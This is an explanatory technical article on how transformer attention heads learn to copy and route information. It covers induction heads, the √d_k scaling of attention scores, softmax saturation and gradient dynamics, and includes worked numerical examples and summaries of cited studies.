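# How attention heads learn to copy and route information during training

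## What attention heads do when they copy or route information

An attention head moves information from one place in a text to another. It is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. The rest of the network works on each place in the text separately, so when a letter gives a surname in its opening line and the model has to produce it again at the end, attention heads bring the name forward. A head's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them until the head picks out places that help with prediction.

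### Tokens, the residual stream and the loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. For each position in the sequence, the model holds a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary entry, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it as the exact sum of the token's embedding, a vector for the position in models that use one, and the contribution of every earlier component. Because components only add, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

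Multi-layer perceptrons and attention layers both add to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptrons process information within a position, while attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream.

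After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary entry, the logit of that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. During training, the loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of text. In ordinary training the loss contains no term for attention, so a head learns where to attend only because attending there improves the prediction.

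### How a head computes its output

The formula in general use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. With W_Q, W_K and W_V it turns the residual stream vector x at each position into a query, a key and a value. For position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j, that is, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It divides the result by the square root of the head dimension d_k, the length of the query and key vectors:

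score_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

The division keeps typical scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The result is the attention score, which many papers call an attention logit. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights:

a_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_l exp(score_il)

In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Otherwise, the model could read the next token directly from the training text. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. A head can attend to at most T positions, where T is the context length.

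*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading the attention formula one row at a time, as a lookup in a memory. The query at position i is a request, and the keys are addresses. The attention weights measure how well each address matches the request, and the head returns a weighted average of the contents stored at those addresses.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged the same computation in a way that most later work on attention heads has kept. They multiplied the value and output matrices together, W_OV = W_O W_V, so that the head's contribution at position i becomes

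output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

The query and key matrices combine in the same way, since the score equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_k. The head therefore consists of two circuits that share no weight matrices. The QK circuit, made of the query and key weights, determines the attention weights a_ij, while the OV circuit, made of the value and output weights, determines what information the head moves from the positions it attends to.

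Elhage and colleagues support the split with a thought experiment in which a model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those attention weights frozen. If the model has attention layers but no perceptrons, and we ignore the rescaling of vectors between layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only other nonlinear step. The separation also causes a characteristic error. A single head in a one-layer model can raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends to "keep", and the OV circuit has no access to whether the token receiving the information is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also raise the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their models.

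A head can also move only a small part of the information at a position, because its value vector is much smaller than the residual stream. In the models studied, a value vector typically had 64 numbers, while the residual stream had 768 per position. The two circuits are less independent during training than the formula suggests, because gradient descent adjusts both to reduce the same loss.

### Routing and copying

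Routing, in what follows, means moving any information between positions. Copying is the narrower case in which the moved token itself becomes the prediction.

Much routing does not involve copying. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a head that attends to the previous token. When "went" follows "John", the head writes information at the position of "went" indicating that the previous token is a name and that the name resembles John. The model does not predict "John" there, but later layers can use this information about the context. Elhage and colleagues also mention heads in somewhat larger models that carry a mixture of gender, number and tense information from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms.

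Most heads in their one-layer models copy. They raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, and they attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. The line between copying and routing is not always sharp. Tokenizers often store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and then raise the probability of "alph". A reader would call that copying the name, but it is routing under the definition above because the output token differs from the attended token.

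Two types of head matter most for repeated text. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and writes information about it into the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gives a formal definition. If the tokens at positions i and j are the same and i comes earlier, an induction head attends strongly from j to i + 1, and its output raises the logit of the token at i + 1.

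*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens repeated in the same order, because the rule should hold whatever the tokens are. On ordinary text, a simpler kind of head could also meet the definition by attending to any earlier token that is likely to come next. It can't do this on random tokens, because they lack the patterns that make one token likely to follow another in ordinary text.

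### A worked example: A B C A

In the sequence A B C A, each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and the model has to predict the token after the final A. If the pattern repeats, that token is B. The relevant position is the earlier position whose content the model needs for the current prediction. Here, that is position 2, which holds B.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and writes "preceded by A" into the residual stream. Position 2 now carries both its own token, B, and the fact that an A came before it. The same head writes "preceded by B" at position 3 and "preceded by C" at position 4. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trace the circuit on a nearly identical sequence in *What Survives the Reset*. They note that such a head has to select by position and ignore content. In the two previous-token heads they measured, 97 to 98% of the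 query and key was constant from token to token.

An induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose previous token matches the current token. Suppose its head dimension is 4, with one coordinate each for A, B, C and "nothing before". Its query at position 4 comes from the current token, A, and is (4, 0, 0, 0). Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head wrote at each position. The key at position 2 is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the other keys have their 2 in a different coordinate. The dot product at position 2 is 8, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 4. The other scores are 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of 54.6 / 57.6, or 0.948.

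| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing before | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 | 0.017 |

If the OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of a token that receives all of the head's attention, and proportionally less to a token that receives only part of it, then B gains 4.74, A gains 0.17 from its two positions combined, and C gains 0.09. If the vocabulary held only these three tokens and no other component contributed, the model would give B a probability of 98%, and the loss would be 0.02 if B did follow.

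If the OV circuit stays the same but the head spreads its attention evenly, with a weight of 0.25 on each position, A gains 2.5 because it occurs twice, and B and C gain 1.25 each. The model then gives A a probability of 64% and B 18%. The loss rises to 1.70 because the head still copies correctly but now copies from all four positions at once.

The example works only if the note "preceded by A" is stored separately from the token itself. If "preceded by A" and "is an A" used the same directions in the residual stream, the query would also match positions 1 and 4, and the head would partly copy A. To prevent this, Fittschen and colleagues gave the current token and the previous token separate sets of 64 directions when they built an induction circuit by hand. The example also explains why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. The key at position 2 must contain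 information about position 1, and the residual stream at position 2 has none until a head in an earlier layer copies it there.

Real contexts are longer, so they need a larger gap between the relevant position's score and the others. A gap of 4 gives 95% of the attention to one position out of 4, but only about 18% to one out of 256. Fittschen and colleagues built heads by hand with an average score of 12 for a match. On sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, those heads placed 0.74 to 0.81 of their attention on the right position before any training. An exact gap of 12 over 256 positions would give more than 0.99. The shortfall probably comes from variation around the average and from the parts of the queries and keys that the researchers left random.

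### Attention to a position and use of its content

A high attention weight on a position does not mean that a head moves much information from it. Elhage and colleagues found that when an induction head has no earlier match to attend to, it attends to the first token of the text. The value vector there is small, so the head moves almost nothing even though its attention weight is close to one. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position to indicate how large a vector the head moves.

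A single head can also be better at finding a token than at copying it. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines induction heads in six masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The part of the score that comes from matching neighbouring tokens reached 2.7 to 8.3, while every other part stayed below 2.4, so the lookup clearly depends on this match. Copying was weaker in one representative head, whose OV circuit made the attended token the top prediction for only about one in five tokens across the whole vocabulary. The head can still add to other heads' support for the attended token, but its attention pattern would overstate what it does alone.

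Such pictures can also mislead about causes. In the worked example, the induction head attends to B because of the A before it, yet it puts hardly any weight on that A. Elhage and colleagues argue that induction heads in general have attention patterns that are easy to see but impossible to explain without considering the previous-token head.

### From even attention to one position

Before training, a head spreads its attention almost evenly across positions. Random weights of ordinary size produce nearly equal scores, so the softmax gives each of the T positions a weight near 1/T. Fittschen and colleagues measured this with the same test of repeated random tokens. In a randomly initialized model, the average attention to the correct position was about 0.006, compared with their chance estimate of 0.008. In a model of the same design that they had trained on 100 million words of English,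 one induction head scored 0.70 and one previous-token head scored 0.99.

At the start of training, the relevant position supplies only about 1/T of the head's output, mixed with content from all the other positions. How does gradient descent, guided only by the next-token loss, find weights that single out that position?

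## Why attention scores are divided by the square root of the dimension

Gradient descent changes where a head attends by changing its scores, which affect the loss only through the softmax. If the random starting weights produce very large scores, the head begins training with nearly all of its attention on arbitrary positions, and small changes in the scores make almost no difference. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by √d_k to prevent this. Their argument is about the start of training and depends on how large the starting weights are.

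### The variance argument

Before the transformer, a common way to compare a query with a key was additive attention, which passes both vectors through a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which additive attention and unscaled dot products performed similarly when the vectors' dimension, d_k, was small, but additive attention did better when d_k was larger. They suspected that dot products grow in magnitude as d_k increases, pushing the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small.

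"Attention Is All You Need" explains why dot products grow with the dimension by assuming that the components of the query and the key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is the sum of d_k terms q_m k_m, one per component. Each term has mean 0, because the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. Its variance is the mean of q_m² times the mean of k_m², which is 1. The variances of independent terms add up, so the dot product has variance d_k and standard deviation √d_k. Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1 for any head dimension. The original transformer used d_k = 64, so it divided the dot products by 8.

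The softmax output depends only on the differences between scores. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), which proposes normalizing queries and keys to keep scores bounded, illustrates this with scores of 760, 752 and 750. These produce the same attention weights as 12, 4 and 2, with more than 99.9% of the attention going to the highest-scoring position.

To find how the weights respond to a small change, take one query and write s_j for the score of position j and a_j for its attention weight. Raising s_j increases both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, and the quotient rule gives

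∂a_j / ∂s_j = a_j (1 − a_j)

∂a_j / ∂s_l = −a_j a_l, for l ≠ j

The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian of the softmax. Every gradient that reaches the query and key weights of a head passes through it. When one attention weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, a state called saturation, every entry contains a factor close to 0, and the QK circuit almost stops learning. The derivative at the maximum position also vanishes, since 1 − a_j goes to 0 as a_j goes to 1, although *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a review, describes the gradients as approaching zero for all positions except the maximum.

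With two positions, the derivatives of the attention weights with respect to the scores all have the same size, a(1 − a), where a is either weight. This size is largest, at 0.25, when the scores are equal. A score gap of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and a derivative of 0.197, while a gap of 8 gives a derivative of about 0.0003. At d_k = 64, dividing by √d_k reduces a gap of 8 to a gap of 1, which raises the derivative almost 600-fold. The division also makes each score eight times less sensitive to the query, so the gradient that reaches the query grows only about 73-fold.

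A trained copying head may need to put nearly all of its attention on one position, but saturation is harmful early in training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, because the head has not yet learned which position that should be. The OV circuit of a saturated head can still learn, since its gradient does not pass through the softmax, but it learns from the content of an arbitrary position.

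Bernhard (2023), in *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer*, simulated the effect by drawing 500 random queries and 32 random keys of dimension 16 and plotting the attention weight on one key. Without the division, most weights were close to 0, with a long tail towards 1. With it, the distribution was only mildly skewed. Bernhard also pointed out that dividing by √d_k corrects for the dimension of the vectors but not for large components, which also produce large dot products, or for the number of keys, which affects how the softmax behaves.

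Bernhard proposed dividing by the sum of the lengths of all the keys instead. This preserved the shape of the distribution better in a simulation with 32 keys of dimension 256, but that is a doubtful goal. Such keys have a length of about 16, so the divisor is about 512 and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Every position then receives close to 1/32 of the attention, so the head hardly selects among them. Bernhard reported promising preliminary experiments with real transformers but called for more systematic tests.

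### How large scores are in real models

Whether query and key components have variance 1 depends on the starting weights and the width of the residual stream. Most current models apply layer normalization or a similar operation before attention, which rescales each residual stream vector so that its coordinates have a variance of about 1. Each query or key component is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so if the stream has width d_model and the weights have standard deviation σ, the component has variance d_model σ². The dot product of a query and a key then has a standard deviation of d_model σ² √d_k. Dividing by √d_k gives a score with a standard deviation of d_model σ², which no longer depends on the head dimension but still depends on the width.

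GPT-style models often start with σ = 0.02. The table shows the result for d_k = 64. It also gives the softmax derivative for two positions whose scores differ by √2 times the standard deviation of the scores, which is a typical gap between two independent scores.

| Model width | Standard deviation before division | Standard deviation after division | Derivative before division | Derivative after division |
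|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 1.6 | about 0.00000001 | 0.08 |

Without the division, a head would start out saturated at a width of 4,096 but not at 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. At 768, the division raises the softmax's derivative about eightfold but makes the scores eight times less sensitive to the queries, so at the typical gap between scores, the gradient reaching the queries is about the same with or without it. Initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 give query and key components a variance of 1 only at a width of 2,500. Theorists usually make the variance of the weights proportional to 1/width instead, so Vaswani and colleagues' assumption of unit variance holds at every width.

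Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, get a far smaller standard deviation before division, 0.0032, for the same head dimension and starting weights because they assume an input vector of length 1. A layer-normalized vector of width 768 has a squared length of 768, and multiplying 0.0032 by 768 gives the 2.5 in the table.

One group of researchers trained models without query weights, in which each head uses a slice of the residual stream directly as its query. They calculated that this makes the starting scores about 1.8 times larger, so they divided by 2√d_k to prevent early saturation. With layer-normalized inputs, however, dividing by √d_k would give the scores a standard deviation of only about 0.55, which is not close to saturating the softmax. The model without query weights matched the validation loss of a full GPT-2-sized model, 2.944, with 8% fewer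 parameters outside the embeddings. But the researchers also raised its peak learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0016, so the comparison can't show how much the divisor contributed.

### Starting point and learning rate

The division does not limit what a head can compute. For a trained head with d_k = 64, dividing the query weights by 8 and removing the division from the formula gives exactly the same scores. Karbevski and Mijoski prove more generally that multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix, and its keys by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, leaves every score unchanged.

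Dividing the scores by √d_k trains differently from scaling down the initial query weights by the same factor. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a constant multiplier like this can always move into the weights after training but generally can't move into the initialization, because it also affects the gradients. Let U = W_Q / √d_k be the effective query matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient for W_Q is the gradient for U divided by √d_k. A step of plain gradient descent on W_Q is therefore √d_k times smaller than a step taken directly on U, and its effect on U is smaller by another factor of √d_k. U moves as if its learning rate were d_k times lower, or 64 times lower for d_k = 64.

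Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This cancels one of the two factors of 8, so the effective learning rate for the query weights falls by a factor of 8 instead of 64. Under either optimizer, dividing by √d_k amounts to starting with smaller query weights and training them more slowly.

Setting the query weights to zero at the start, as Yang and colleagues recommend, also avoids large starting scores. Every score is then zero and attention is exactly even, whatever the divisor. The query weights still receive a gradient because the keys are not zero, and after one step the scores generally differ. Because the head doesn't start saturated, any reason to prefer one divisor over another must come from its effect during training.

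### Dividing by d_k instead

The variance argument assumes that queries and keys are independent, but training makes them dependent. The gradient for a query is a weighted sum of the keys, so each step moves the query along directions where the keys already lie. Suppose the products q_m k_m come to average 0.5 for a matching query and key. Their sum, 0.5 d_k, grows in proportion to d_k, whereas a sum of independent terms typically grows only with √d_k. After division by √d_k, the score is 4 at d_k = 64 and 16 at d_k = 1,024. If the other scores are near 0, a score of 4 still leaves a usable gradient, but a score of 16 reduces the two-position derivative to about one ten-millionth. Dividing by d_k would give a score of 0.5 at both sizes.

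For this reason, Yang and colleagues divide by d_k in their maximal update parametrization. Its rules change a network's initialization, learning rates and multipliers as it gets wider, so that an update has a similar effect in every layer at any width. They are meant to let engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. A constant factor makes the divisor equal to the usual √d_k at a chosen base size. With a base of d_k = 64, the divisor is 8 at that size and 128 at d_k = 1,024, where the usual rule would give 32.

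Yang and colleagues measured how much attention scores changed during the first four Adam steps in models of different widths. Under standard rules, the change grew with width after a single step, but under their own rules it stayed bounded. They also trained a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with settings found on a model of about 40 million parameters. It reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, although the rerun used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different treatment of token positions. Learning rates and initialization also differed in both comparisons, so the results support the full set of rules more than the attention divisor alone.

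The growth argument also has limited application in practice, because many model families, including GPT-3, get wider by adding heads while keeping d_k fixed. For these models, √d_k and d_k are both constants, so the choice between them only sets the overall size of the scores.

The size of the divisor can matter even when the head dimension is fixed. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) compared models of width 128 and 512, both with a head dimension of 32, at learning rates spaced a factor of four apart. With the maximal update rule, the best learning rate was the same at both widths. With the standard square-root divisor, which makes the scores nearly six times larger, the best rate was four times higher in the wider model. Growth of the scores with head dimension can't explain this shift, because d_k was the same in both models. The practical effect on the loss was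 small. With the square-root divisor, the wider model reached a loss of 2.986 at the narrow model's best rate and 2.958 at its own, compared with a best loss of 2.951 under the maximal update rule.

### Identical heads and the many-head limit

Dividing by d_k has a drawback when heads are very large. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) worked out the limit of training by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches, as d_k goes to infinity and the number of heads stays fixed. They found that a stable limit requires division by d_k, but for a different reason from the one Yang and colleagues give. With division by √d_k, smaller updates to the queries and keys could offset the correlation between them, but the gradients flowing backwards through the network would still grow without bound after two or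 more steps.

If scores are divided by d_k, all the heads in a layer become identical as d_k goes to infinity, so the layer computes only what a single head could. With unit-variance components, the starting scores have a standard deviation of 1/√d_k, which is 0.125 at d_k = 64, 0.03 at 1,024 and zero in the limit. In the limit, every head therefore starts by spreading its attention evenly. The heads have different random weights, but each score averages over infinitely many coordinates, so the differences average out, both at the start and at later training steps.

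Such a layer could not have one head that attends to the preceding token and another that finds an earlier name. The collapse would leave each layer with only one attention pattern, but this alone would not rule out the induction circuit, because its two heads are in different layers.

Bordelon and colleagues saw the trend in vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. After 2,500 training steps, the variance between heads fell in proportion to 1/d_k² as heads grew when scores were divided by d_k, but it did not fall when they were divided by √d_k. In small language models trained for 10,000 steps on web text, increasing the head dimension helped substantially more with √d_k than with d_k. These models started from eight heads of dimension 8 in each of four layers, and some reached losses of only about 5, so the results are weak evidence about the best divisor for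 a large model. In the vision experiments, good settings carried over between head dimensions about equally well with both divisors when the query and key updates were rescaled to match, which weakens the case that reusing settings requires dividing by d_k.

Bordelon and colleagues propose an alternative limit in which d_k stays fixed and the number of heads goes to infinity. Each head then evolves randomly and independently of the others, and the layer's combined output becomes predictable because it averages over so many heads. The heads keep varied attention patterns throughout training with either divisor. This limit is closer to how GPT-3 and similar model families grow. The exact theory covers only stochastic gradient descent over a fixed number of steps; for Adam, the researchers relied on rough scaling arguments.

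Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, showed that at initialization, when query and key weights are independent, dividing by d_k turns attention in an infinitely wide network into a plain average over positions. Starting with equal query and key weights avoids this, because each position then attends mostly to itself. Even so, no choice of fixed attention weights lets such a network reproduce the infinite-width behaviour of a convolution, a layer that combines each pixel with its neighbours.

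Dividing by √d_k keeps the attention scores random at any width. With a single head, the same random attention pattern affects every coordinate of the output, so the coordinates remain dependent and the output does not follow a Gaussian distribution. Most theory of wide networks is simpler when outputs follow this bell curve. Hron and colleagues proved that the output becomes Gaussian as the number of heads goes to infinity along with the width. In their simulation at dimension 1,000, the output was clearly not Gaussian with one head but was close to Gaussian with 100.

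Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, point out that real models have between 1 and 128 heads. They derived the infinite-width limit for a fixed number of heads with the standard square root. In this limit, the scores converge to Gaussian random numbers. The output is Gaussian for any given set of scores, so overall it is a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads. The result applies to a single untrained layer whose heads are each as wide as its input, which is much wider than in practice. But it confirms that under the usual division, heads start with different preferences for positions even in a very wide model. Gradient descent can then strengthen different preferences in different heads.

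### Tests with sharper attention

The standard divisor can also leave attention too even. This is the opposite of saturation, but it makes the softmax derivatives small too. If a head spreads its attention equally over 256 positions, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is about 0.004, so raising one score moves little attention.

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, studied a task on which this seems to matter. Each image had four quadrants, with a handwritten 1 or 2 in each of two opposite corners and a picture of clothing in each of the other two. The correct answer was the type of clothing at the top right if the digits matched, and at the bottom left if they didn't. The training signal covered only the final answer, so the model had to discover that the digits determine where to look. A model that recognizes clothing but picks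 the quadrant at random gets 40 to 55% right.

Small vision transformers with seven layers and d_k = 64 quickly reached that level and then hardly improved, often for more than a hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Some then improved abruptly, which Hoffmann and colleagues called a Eureka-moment. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 70%.

They then changed the divisor, which they call the temperature. Some runs used 1/3 instead of √64 = 8, which makes the scores 24 times larger. A schedule called heat treatment raised the divisor from 1/3 to 8 over the first half of training. NormSoftmax, a method from earlier work, divides by the measured standard deviation of the dot products or the default divisor, whichever is smaller.

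| Divisor | Successful runs | Average epoch of the Eureka-moment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (default) | 7 of 10 | 207.4 |
| 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 66.6 |
| 1/3 rising to 8 (heat treatment) | 10 of 10 | 74.0 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28.2 |
| NormSoftmax with heat treatment | 10 of 10 | 17.5 |

Divisors larger than the default reduced the number of successful runs, to as few as 3 of 10. The averages in the table cover only successful runs, whose final accuracy was about 89 to 90% in every row. Success rates differed more between settings when Hoffmann and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule. Across 36 combinations of schedule and random seed, the default succeeded 4 times, the divisor of 1/3 succeeded 20 times, heat treatment 25 times and NormSoftmax all 36 times.

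In the unsuccessful runs, simple classifiers could identify the digits from every layer, but the model never compared the two digits. Its early layers paid little attention to the digits and spread that attention evenly over them. With the default divisor, the gradients for the first layer's query and key weights were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those for its value weights, and they came mostly from the clothing. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the main cause was locally even attention rather than saturation. Every run they trained for 3,000 epochs succeeded, so the gradients were small but not zero.

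Their results fit the score sizes calculated above. When the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the width is 768, dot products have a standard deviation of 2.5, so dividing by 8 brings their variance well below the value of 1 that Vaswani and colleagues aimed for. NormSoftmax would divide by 2.5 instead.

The remedy did not always work in a harder version of the task, where the digit and clothing picture in each row were swapped at random so that the model could not rely on fixed locations. The default failed in all four runs. A divisor of 1/3 and heat treatment each succeeded in one of four runs, and NormSoftmax succeeded in three, although Hoffmann and colleagues had not tuned the divisor for this version. Enlarging the query and key gradients directly had solved the original task in all ten runs, with an average Eureka-moment at epoch 119, but it failed in all four runs of the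 harder version. Rescaling enlarges the whole gradient without changing which parts of the image it comes from.

They also tested one-layer, four-head transformers on a copying task with no images. The input was four numbers between 0 and 10. The model had to output the third number if exactly one of the first two was even, and the fourth otherwise. Three of five runs succeeded with the default divisor, four with heat treatment and all five with NormSoftmax.

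When RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, was trained on Wikipedia text, NormSoftmax made a sudden improvement come earlier. It also raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model that labeled handwritten characters from examples in its context. Since NormSoftmax adjusts the divisor for each input, head and layer throughout training, these results don't show whether a better fixed divisor would have been enough.

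## How one gradient step changes where a head looks

An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly until gradient descent raises some scores and lowers others. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived the exact size and direction of the change for a single head. A score rises if the value at its position would reduce the loss more than the head's current average does, and falls if it would reduce the loss less.

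### The gradient of a single score

At position i, the head computes o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, an average of the values v_j at positions j, weighted by a_ij. Backpropagation, which calculates gradients by working backwards from the loss L, gives the error signal at i, u_i = ∂L/∂o_i. This vector points in the direction in which changing o_i would raise the loss fastest, so moving o_i the opposite way reduces the loss.

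Because o_i is a weighted sum, the derivative of the loss with respect to one attention weight is a dot product:

∂L/∂a_ij = u_i · v_j = b_ij

A negative b_ij means that more attention to j would lower the loss. Agarwal and colleagues call b_ij the compatibility of the value with the error signal. The name is easy to misread, because more attention to a highly compatible value would raise the loss.

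Changing one score changes every attention weight in the row, so the chain rule adds up the effects on all of them. With the softmax derivatives given earlier, a_j(1 − a_j) for the position itself and −a_j a_l for the others, the sum becomes

∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij (b_ij − b̄_i), where b̄_i = Σ_l a_il b_il

Here s_ij is the score and b̄_i is the average of b over all positions, weighted by attention. Because of the factor a_ij, a position with little attention gets only a small gradient, however useful its value is. The bracket compares b at that position with the average. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so scores rise where b is below average and fall where it is above.

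Litman (2025) had published the same formula four months earlier in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*. Oursland (2025) points out in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* that it holds for any softmax inside a network and any loss. Oursland also notes that the gradients in a row always add up to zero, so pressure to raise one score comes with pressure to lower others.

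We can calculate b for the sequence A B C A from the first worked example. With even attention and an OV circuit that adds 5 to the logit of a fully attended token, the model gave A a probability of 64% and B and C 18% each, although B was correct. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Multiplying this derivative by 5 gives b.

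| Position | Token | b | b minus the average | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.18 | 2.38 | +0.60 |
| 2 | B | −4.09 | −4.88 | −1.22 |
| 3 | C | 0.91 | 0.12 | +0.03 |
| 4 | A | 3.18 | 2.38 | +0.60 |

Subtracting a tenth of each gradient from the scores raises the weight on B from 0.25 to 0.28 and lowers the loss from 1.70 to 1.48. The score for C hardly changes because copying C, though a mistake, is only slightly worse than what the head does on average. If C's b had been 0.5, which is below the average, its score would have risen.

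### From scores to query and key weights

Training can't set scores directly. It changes the weights that produce queries and keys, and the division by √d_k appears in both gradients as a multiplier:

∂L/∂q_i = (1/√d_k) Σ_j a_ij (b_ij − b̄_i) k_j

∂L/∂k_j = (1/√d_k) Σ_i a_ij (b_ij − b̄_i) q_i

As a simpler case, suppose a head attends evenly to four positions and b = (−1, 0, 0, 0), so only the first value helps. The average of b is −0.25. The gradient is 0.25 × (−1 + 0.25) = −0.1875 for the first score and 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.0625 for each of the others. With learning rate η, a descent step moves the query by (0.25 η/√d_k)(k_1 − k̄), where k̄ is the average key. The query moves towards what distinguishes the first key from the rest. If k_1 equals the average key, the query does not move, however useful the first value is.

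Computing the scores divides by √d_k a second time, so the effect of this step on them carries a factor of 1/d_k. Long keys can offset this factor. If the four keys are orthogonal and each has a squared length of d_k, as unit-variance components would give on average, the step widens the score gap by 0.25 η, as much as a direct step on the scores would.

A head uses the same query and key matrices at every position in every text, so the gradient for each matrix sums contributions from the whole batch. Contributions that recur across texts accumulate, while those that point in different directions tend to cancel.

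Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what remains after this averaging when an attention-only transformer with very small starting weights trains on ordinary text. To leading order, the query-key weights measure how well one token predicts what follows another, based on how often words occur together in the training text. As in the formula for a single score, the calculation subtracts an average. They tested this on a three-layer model with a 3,000-word vocabulary, trained on simple children's stories. At a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

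In Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public training checkpoints, Im and colleagues also found strong early agreement in the attention weights of every layer except the first. The agreement weakened as training went on. A head's earliest preferences therefore seem to be broad associations, such as the one between "fish" and "pond". These can't form an induction circuit, because the circuit needs two heads that do different things and the leading term is the same in every layer.

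### When the gradient is small

If b is −1 at the relevant position and 0 everywhere else, the gradient of that position's score is −a(1 − a), where a is the attention weight on that position. The gradient's magnitude is greatest when a = 1/2.

| Attention | Weight on the relevant position | Gradient of its score |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 1,000 positions | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Even over 4 positions | 0.25 | −0.1875 |
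| Concentrated on the relevant one of 4 | 0.97 | −0.029 |
| Concentrated on a wrong one of 4 | 0.01 | −0.0099 |

Learning starts slowly in long contexts because attention spread evenly over T positions gives each one a weight of only 1/T. With 1,000 positions, the gradient on the relevant score is nearly 190 times smaller than with four. A causal mask reduces this effect near the start of a text, where each position has fewer earlier positions to attend to.

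Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated the query and key gradients of an untrained transformer as the context becomes very long. If the starting scores vary little, the gradients tend to zero even when all the tokens are different. For layer-normalized, unrelated tokens, this happens when the standard deviation of the scores is below √(2 ln T), which is about 3.9 at a context length T of 2,048. In contexts of realistic length, they expect gradients to vanish only below about half that value, and their measurements at lengths of 2,048 to 8,192 agreed. The score spreads of 0.31 and 1.6 calculated earlier for models of width 768 and 4,096 are both below this lower threshold.

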